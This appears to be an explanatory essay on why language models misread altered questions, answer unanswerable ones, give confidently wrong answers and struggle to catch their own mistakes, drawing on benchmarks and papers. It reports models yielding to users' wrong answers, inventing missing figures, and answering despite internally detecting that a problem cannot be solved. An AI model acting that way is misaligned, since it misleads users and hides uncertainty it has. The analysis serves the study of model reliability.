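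All of these results come from one question or close variants of it, so they show how an error can arise but are weak evidence of how often it does. *BrainBench* (2026) tests about twenty kinds of trap. On questions overloaded with irrelevant detail, models averaged 70.0%, ranging from 40% for the older GPT-4o Mini to 93% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions with an unstated physical condition, like the need to bring the car, they averaged 40.0%, and the best model reached 73%. The car-wash question has both features, but irrelevant detail by itself seems to be the easier problem.

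A user's own opinion is another detail that shouldn't affect the answer. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their counterintuitive problems and presented it as the user's view. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level when the user gave just a number, and by 7% when the user added a faulty argument that the researchers had written. When the argument came from another model's real mistake, accuracy fell by 34%. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce these drops.

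### Questions that can't be answered as asked

A dog owner writes that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. A model should abstain from answering and ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a large test of whether models notice such gaps. The test draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing facts, unclear intentions and answers that nobody knows.

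The 20 models in the test did well on questions with no known answer but were unreliable on most other kinds. Size hardly mattered. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Training models to reason at length made them less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Across two reasoning models, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. Some of the questions were word problems with everything removed except the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing figures and solved the resulting problem. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy on answerable questions but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it.

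In many cases the written reasoning contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem can be solved, but do not state this in their answers. "Misreading" is therefore a poor description of some of these failures, since the model detects that the problem can't be solved and answers anyway. The most likely cause is training that rewards answers over admissions of ignorance, which the next section covers.

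The 24% figure is less well supported than its frequent citation suggests. It is based on two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, all small compared with the leading systems. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1, the one leading reasoning model in the test. The language model that judged whether each response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when to abstain improved the results considerably.

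Ambiguous questions are a related problem. The system can answer them, but it has to choose a meaning first. "How many customers do we have?" might refer to everyone who has registered or only to those who have bought something. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested systems that answer such questions by querying a company database. A model with 32 billion parameters, prompted directly, answered all 16 ambiguous questions in the final test without asking what the user meant. The resulting number doesn't show which meaning the model chose, so the reader has no warning that it may be the wrong one.

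Lee's own system used a smaller model with a list of the company's definitions and a fixed rule to ask for clarification if a phrase fit two definitions. It handled only 4 of the 16 questions correctly. Before the test, Lee had removed five phrases from the system's word list after finding that they could only have come from the test questions. The larger model never saw the definitions, which made the ambiguity harder for it to detect. The data were artificial, the 16 questions came from two templates, and the models belonged to an older family, Qwen2.5. The study therefore shows that the failure occurs, but not how common it is in current systems.

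### Exam questions with a small change

Medical exams are often used to show what language models can do. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. In their example, the deleted option was "Reassurance". A model that works out what the patient needs should reject the other original options.

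All six models lost accuracy, even though the researchers prompted each to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 right answers to 57, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, fell from 55 to 29.

Bedi and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that a system that reasons through the case should be unaffected because the medicine hasn't changed. A test-taker can answer the original questions by choosing the most plausible option without being certain of it, whereas "None of the other answers" is right only if every other option is wrong. Doctors might lose marks on the altered questions too, and the study had no human comparison. But every model faced the same difficulty, and Llama lost 26 questions while DeepSeek-R1 lost 6. With 68 questions, the differences between models with similar results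 are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A single restrictive word can also change the right answer. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 practice questions about Scrum, a method for organising software teams. The models' best scores ranged from about 91% to 97%, above the pass mark of 85%. The researchers then looked at questions that every model got wrong.

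One of these was the true-or-false statement "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal." The backlog is the team's list of work, and Scrum's official rules require it to have such a goal, so the answer key marks the statement "false". All three models answered "true" under every style of prompt. Their written reasoning showed that they had recalled the link between backlog and goal, and Vilar and colleagues conclude that the models gave too little weight to "might".

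The models' answer here is defensible, since anything that must happen also might happen. A better example is a question about when a team should refine the items on its backlog. The models chose an option that allowed this during a Sprint, the team's fixed period of work, but only for items that the team had not refined earlier. Teams can refine items during a Sprint, but the condition makes the option wrong. This is misreading in the plain sense, because the models accepted a statement and overlooked its condition. Vilar and colleagues chose these questions because every model failed them, so the questions illustrate a kind of error but don't measure how often it occurs.

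### The pull of the familiar question

The usual explanation for errors like these is that a model gives a familiar answer when a question resembles a familiar one. Language models learn from text in which "switch" nearly always follows the Monty Hall problem. When an altered puzzle keeps most of the original's words, those words raise the probability of "switch", and the changed condition may not lower it enough.

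The riddle experiment offers the most direct support. For each model and riddle, Fascendini and colleagues compared how closely the model could reproduce the original with how well it answered. Better recall was associated with more correct answers to the original and fewer to the altered version. The effects were moderate. Where a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, recall one standard deviation higher corresponds to a chance of about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version. A general weakness at riddles would have lowered both results, so the opposite directions are good evidence that memory of the original interferes with answering the altered version.

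The models also followed common opinion on a Scrum question, which asked whether the Product Owner, who manages the backlog, is "the main person responsible" for engaging with stakeholders. The official guide gives this job to the whole team, though much online advice would suggest the answer is yes. All three models answered "true", even when prompted to justify their answer from the guide.

A model that remembers the original riddle can still answer the altered version correctly, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same share of the riddles, but one got 86.0% of the altered versions right and the other got 34.6%. Something in how developers train a model must determine whether it follows the changed words or repeats the remembered answer, but the riddle study doesn't identify what.

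Researchers also have trouble telling when a model is relying on memory rather than other habits. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered the examples in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Some of the models' answers contradicted the altered examples, so the models can't have derived them from what they were given. They might have remembered the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from widely used languages, but the study doesn't separate these two explanations.

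The car-wash question stretches the explanation further, because no famous puzzle has "walk" as its answer. The question instead resembles a whole class of ordinary questions about short trips, in which walking usually is the better choice. Once "familiar" covers whole classes of question, the theory becomes hard to refute, because almost any wrong answer resembles something common. The comparison with the coffee shop is more useful because it tests a precise claim, that the model treats the overriding condition as just one more consideration when that condition should decide the answer.

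### Newer models, faulty questions and human readers

Newer models do better on many of these tests, and they have improved quickly on nonsense questions. The second version of BullshitBench, a public test, has 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense, covering software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a company that ranks language models, describes results for more than 80 models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half of the time until the third quarter of 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models objected more than 70% of the time. *BrainBench* shows a similar range on false premises, from 7% for GPT-4o Mini to 100% for Claude Haiku and Opus.

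Larger models did no better in *AbstentionBench*, so these gains probably come from changes in training, which is also Arena's interpretation. It is less clear what has improved. The three language models that grade BullshitBench answers agree about 80% of the time, and one of them is a Claude model. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the score heavily rewards openly refusing to engage with the question. If so, a model that spots the problem but responds more helpfully could score worse than one that refuses. A plain objection may be what a sincere but confused user needs, but objecting is a different skill from noticing the confusion.

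The newest models in the altered-question experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The tested models' scores are therefore best taken as a lower limit on what current systems can do. Famous test questions also quickly become less useful. A model that now recommends driving to the car wash may have learned to account for unstated conditions, or it may have been trained on that question, and only testing it on new questions can show which.

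Some apparent errors come from faults in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum. In the Scrum study, one question asks where a team records its most important improvements. The answer key gives the Product Backlog, but all the models chose the backlog for the next Sprint, which the official guide expressly allows. Lee reclassified 50 of his own questions after a delay, without looking at his earlier labels, and changed his mind about 4 of the 15 ambiguous ones.

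The altered riddles have this problem in a subtler form. If someone describes a boat with several people on board and asks "How is that possible?", the question suggests that something needs explaining, so a model could reasonably guess that the person wants it to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accepted trick answers that also fitted the altered wording, and the gap remained. They also considered the objection that expecting a trick is sensible when nearly every riddle has one, and replied that the models still didn't check whether this one did. Their reply seems right for the puzzles with a definite answer, but less so for the vaguer riddles.

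People misread questions too. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. This mistake, now called the Moses illusion, depends on the false name being close to the true one. Readers miss a figure from the same part of the Bible far more easily than an unrelated name. The error looks much like the ones in language models, since most of the question matches something familiar and the mismatched word has too little effect.

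People in the riddle study seem to show the opposite pattern, because they did better on the altered versions than on the originals. Their usual mistake was to take an original riddle literally. But few participants knew the riddles beforehand, and the researchers excluded the eight responses where someone did, whereas the models had often memorised them. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart, just as the Moses illusion needs people who already know the story of the Ark.

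## Why can a wrong answer come with high confidence?

A language model can be confidently wrong because its training leaves gaps in its knowledge and then rewards guessing. It can also misread a question and answer a different one, for which its confidence may be justified.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their paper, written mostly at OpenAI, gives a mathematical account of where such plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", come from and a separate argument for why later training doesn't get rid of them.

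### Why true training text still produces errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text, so that the probability it gives a piece of text roughly matches how often that text occurs. Post-training then makes the model more useful, often through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The mathematics covers pretraining, under the generous assumption that the training text contains no false statements.

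The central idea is that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai and colleagues define a yes-or-no task called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the examples are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can do this task with a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A model that does badly at this must also generate errors:

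error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the rule gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the rule accepts and their total probability in the source of the training text.

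The inequality comes from adding the rule's two kinds of mistake. Because the mix is half valid text and half errors, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of valid text that the rule rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the rule accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time. If the rule rejects a tenth of the valid text, then (ignoring δ) a tenth of the model's probability lies below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and errors make up the rest of that tenth.

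If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, which is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the true one. The misclassification rate is one half, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

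A model that gives each date a 1 in 365 chance is perfectly calibrated here. Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because if the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling them all by a common factor would improve its fit to the text, and training closes that gap. But the user sees only a date, not the probability the model gave it. This part of the theory explains why a model with very low confidence can state a falsehood in a confident tone, but not why the confidence score itself would be high.

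### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, since no pattern lets anyone work out one person's birthday from another's. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. If 20 out of 100 bird sightings are of species that the observer has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only had pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing from the text.

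With N training examples, the full bound says that the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least the share of facts seen once, minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only about half a percentage point. The term with N is larger, at about 12 points for a million examples. If 20% of facts were seen once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is then only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the term drops to 1.5 points and the minimum rises to 18%. The rule of thumb therefore applies to very large training sets. For those it is close to exact, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the bound.

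Missing facts are only one cause of error, and models also fail at tasks that require no obscure knowledge. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", and two other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7. Language models process text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The paper also mentions questions unlike the training text, which are the closest it comes to the altered puzzles of the previous section. Its example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, but it doesn't work out a bound for such cases.

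Some researchers think that errors are inevitable for every model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all possible models and inputs, then construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. Kalai and colleagues argue against this type of claim, saying that only base models have to err. They give the example of a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which never states a falsehood because it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

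Both results can be true, because the proof by Mohsin and colleagues counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the constructed answer is something else. The proof establishes that no model can answer everything, but not that a model has to make things up. It also doesn't estimate how often errors occur on questions that people ask.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Post-training doesn't teach models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Any chance of being right beats zero, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10,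 and "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and the 25% guess now has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2. The same break-even rule applied to Watson, but here the test designer picks the threshold t first, then sets the penalty so that guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above t.

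| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores better under a light penalty and one that often abstains scores better under a heavy penalty, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. A tester can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at several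 thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate.

They also want the penalties in the main tests, because one extra test for hallucinations has little influence when all the others reward guessing.

The argument has some gaps. The paper identifies the best strategy under a marking scheme but doesn't train a model under the new scheme to see whether it guesses less. It treats every error as equally bad, though the authors acknowledge that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm done, which varies by user and application. They also concede that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's score when its search finds nothing useful.

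Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, is suspicious of the paper's motive. He describes the paper as both an institutional and a technical statement, which lowers expectations by presenting the language model as an aid to work, not a replacement for an encyclopedia. That is a fair point about whose interests the paper serves, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Storchan goes too far when he takes the paper to prove that more training text can't remove errors. The paper's bound on errors about arbitrary facts depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the training text, so adding text that repeats them would lower the bound.

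### Errors and abstention in late 2026

The nearest thing to a test of the proposal since then is AA-Omniscience, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

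When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 before the questions changed in October 2026, according to the test's results page.

Some of this improvement came from guessing less. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 92% means that when GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining, not that 92% of all its answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly, so the extra caution evidently didn't lower its overall accuracy.

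Anthropic's models moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. By those figures, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left its score unchanged. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same change would have lowered the score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 also tends to answer more often when unsure, with a hallucination rate of 50%.

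So the penalty hasn't led every developer to favor abstention. The rise in scores is encouraging for Kalai and colleagues, but it is a weak test of their theory because the models also changed in many other ways over the same year.

Version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions, without the ones that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The order is different for plain accuracy, where Fable 5.1 leads with 68%. The published figures are enough to work out how Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 arrived at their scores, and how the same answers would score under other penalties:

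| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if errors carry no penalty and falls far behind if they carry a heavy one. Excluding partly right answers, about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The last row is a little unfair to it, since a model whose instructions had included the heavier penalty might have declined to answer more often. Its results may also include some answers from an older model that takes over certain questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9% of questions for Fable 5.

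A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The lowest rate on version 1.1 is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, but the lowest on the earlier version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

The main rankings have changed slightly. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index that gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another 10% goes to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions where abstaining still scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

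Even the 5% has an odd side effect. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 22/31. With the index's weights, the higher rate lowers the model's score slightly more than the extra correct answer raises it. The fixed penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose doesn't have this problem.

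### What reinforcement learning does to the number

AA-Omniscience counts answers and abstentions, but a model can abstain sensibly even when its underlying probabilities are poor. Reinforcement learning can distort those probabilities even when it improves the answers.

Suppose a pretrained model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the options of a multiple-choice question. If it picks answers at those rates, it will be right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If it always picks the 40% option, it will be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the probability of that option toward 100%, although it is still right only 40% of the time. This raises the model's score but makes the probability a much worse estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

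That is the extreme case, but something like it happened with GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts comparing the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its results. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The size of the effect may be quite different in current models, which are several generations newer and trained differently. There is still reason to expect some distortion from any training that rewards only right answers.

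Many chat users never see these internal probabilities. If they ask how sure the model is, they get a stated confidence, such as "90%", which is also generated text. The model produces a number that is likely to follow such an answer, and nothing in the process forces that number to match the internal probability.

The internal probability applies to a particular string of words rather than to its meaning, so it isn't quite the right quantity either. If a model spreads its probability equally over three ways of writing the same date, each might get 30% while the date itself gets 90%. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore treat word-level probabilities, stated confidence and the spread of meanings across repeated answers as separate signals in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, since these needn't all measure the same belief.

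### Confidence in a question that nobody asked

The theory so far concerns a model that doesn't know the answer. A model can also answer wrongly because it misreads the question, but Kalai and colleagues deliberately exclude this case. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a response about cellphones. Their definition doesn't count this as an error because an outsider couldn't detect the mistake from the question and response alone. AA-Omniscience is also of little use for studying misreading, since its designers tried to make every question unambiguous.

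A system usually computes its confidence for the question as it has read it. The chance that the user gets a right answer also depends on whether that reading is the one the user meant:

chance of being right = chance the reading is right × chance the answer is right under that reading

The chance that an answer is right is the chance that the system read the question as the asker meant it, times the chance that the answer is right under that reading, plus the chance that the asker meant something else and the answer happens to be right anyway. Take the earlier question "How many customers do we have?" and suppose that 60% of the people who ask it mean everyone who has registered. A system that reads it this way might have good reason to be 95% sure of its count. If the count is wrong under every other meaning, the chance that it is what the asker wanted is only 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%.

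The gap undermines the penalty scheme. With a threshold of 75%, a system that is 95% sure will answer and expect to score 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points. If it is right only 57% of the time, it will average 0.57 − 0.43 × 3 = −0.72, which is worse than abstaining. It would do better still to ask what the user means and then score the expected 0.80, minus any points lost to the delay. But as Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for requesting clarification.

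The 60% in this example is a fact about users, and a company could estimate it from past requests. A model does worse when the wording is clear and it misses a condition. For example, a model that mistakes the golden-sheep puzzle for the classic Monty Hall problem may be almost certain that the contestant should switch. That is correct for the classic problem, but there is no chance that the user meant that problem, so there is no chance that the answer is right.

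Ordinary calibration tests can miss this. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on each of 100 questions, 80 of them clear and 20 ambiguous in the way just described. It will get about 76 of the clear ones and 11 of the ambiguous ones right, for a total of 87. Its confidence is accurate on the clear questions and 38 points too high on the ambiguous ones, but the combined score makes it look only mildly overconfident, by about 8 points. A test with only clear questions would not show the problem at all.

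In principle, a language model's probabilities could account for the different readings. If the training text contains many exchanges in which the same words meant different things, a calibrated base model should split its probability among the different answers and give this one about 57%. This no longer works once the model writes out its reasoning. If the first line adopts the reading "registered customers", the rest of the reasoning and the probability of the final answer depend on that choice. A confidence score taken at the end therefore leaves out the initial uncertainty about the reading. Watson handled this better, at least for answer types, because it lowered its type scores when it was uncertain which type the clue called for.

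### How the answer moves when the wording does

If confidence depends on the reading, and the reading depends on the wording, then a harmless change of wording can change the answer. Bao and colleagues show this with a competition problem that asks about a complex number z satisfying a given equation, with five options. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the original correctly with option E. The researchers then put the same problem to it in seven other forms:

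| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rephrased the opening | E (right) |
| Changed the notation | E (right) |
| Put the equation before the question | A |
| Set it out under headings | A |
| Put the options in a table | A |
| Turned it into a dialogue | none |
| Translated it into Chinese | none |

None of these changes affects the mathematics. The model answered the original correctly, but a user who put the options in a table would have got a wrong answer.

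Bao and colleagues measure this by taking every pair of rewordings and counting how many have the same answer. Here, 4 of the 21 pairs agree, or 19%. This figure makes the model look somewhat more erratic than it was, because the researchers count a missing answer as a disagreement. Among the five versions that got an answer, 4 of the 10 pairs agree.

They then compared several signals with the difficulty of each problem, which they defined as the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics, inconsistency across rewordings had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with difficulty, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word. The difference persisted among problems that the model had answered correctly.

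These correlations are with question difficulty, not with the chance that a given model is wrong, so they don't show how well either signal is calibrated. The models were also fairly small, and the study tracked changes in the answer rather than in a stated confidence percentage. Still, the word-by-word probabilities of a single answer seem to miss much of the instability that appears when someone rephrases the question.

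## Can a system catch its own mistake without outside help?

A system can often catch a wrong guess by answering the question again, because guesses tend to change. It is much less likely to catch a wrong answer that it repeats every time, which can easily happen when it misreads the question.

### Answering the same question several times

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The simplest internal check is to ask several times and count how many answers agree. That works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

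Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which another language program judges. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. H is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread out across the groups.

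A small model called Qwen 0.5B provides an example in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026). It answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and its word probabilities showed no doubt at all. Five repeated answers were D, A, B, D and C. The group shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. That was above the study's threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered B. (A model that was truly certain of "D" would have repeated it, so the study presumably measured the two signals under different settings.)

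Researchers often score such checks by the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. A useless check scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Over 30 pairings of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.698 for the model's own rating of its answer. Semantic entropy also raises false alarms, as when a model sometimes gave the year of a television launch and sometimes the exact date, and the method counted these answers as disagreeing.

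Even an imperfect score can help a system decide when to abstain. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, generated 15 extra answers to each question. Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, got 28% right overall on a set of real web queries. Among the answers that the extra answers supported well enough, 63% were right.

These checks catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

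### Errors that stay the same

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models trivia and science questions, then generated 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. They then tested several checks separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied.

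One of the checks was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while processing a question and answer. The researchers recorded these numbers for many answers already marked right or wrong, then trained the probe to tell the two apart. The table gives the range of the probe's scores on the same scale, where 0.5 means the check is useless.

| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
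|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The collapse of semantic entropy was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected errors on which the repeated answers agreed. The other rows are more informative, because word probabilities and probes don't depend on repeated answers but still did worse on the repeated errors. Probes did best, but they need marked examples, and they did somewhat worse on repeated errors when the training questions came from a different subject.

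Larger models gave fewer wrong answers that changed from sample to sample, but wrong answers that stayed the same were about as common or slightly more so, so the share of errors that repeated sampling can't catch grew with size. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and all of the models are now old, so the trend may not hold for current systems. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also combines entropy with a probe to catch confident errors, but it tests only small models on short answers.

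### Asking the model to review its answer

In self-review, the model is told to look for problems in its own answer and then answer again. In 2023 this often made answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave GPT-4 school arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right. GPT-4 reached 97.5% with that help, but on its own it could not reliably identify which answers to leave unchanged.

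Reasoning models now do much of this reviewing before they reply. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models working on mathematics problems and identified where each first reached an answer. The text after that point made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the later rechecks confirmed the existing answer.

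That last figure overstates the problem, because many of the confirmed answers were right. The count also leaves out any mistake that a model fixed before it reached its first answer. But a training experiment in the same study supports the main point, since models trained on examples with more rechecking gained about 4 points, nearly all from better first answers. Reasoning models no longer seem to change right answers to wrong ones as GPT-4 did, but most of their accuracy comes from their first answers.

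An explicit second review can still help when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, which are hard to find but easy to check. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles from 76% to 94% without making any right answers wrong. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, review corrected 12.75% of the same model's answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

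The results were also mixed when Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Two cases show why the net effect can be misleading:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
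| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (35%) | 122 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19%) | 159 (5%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

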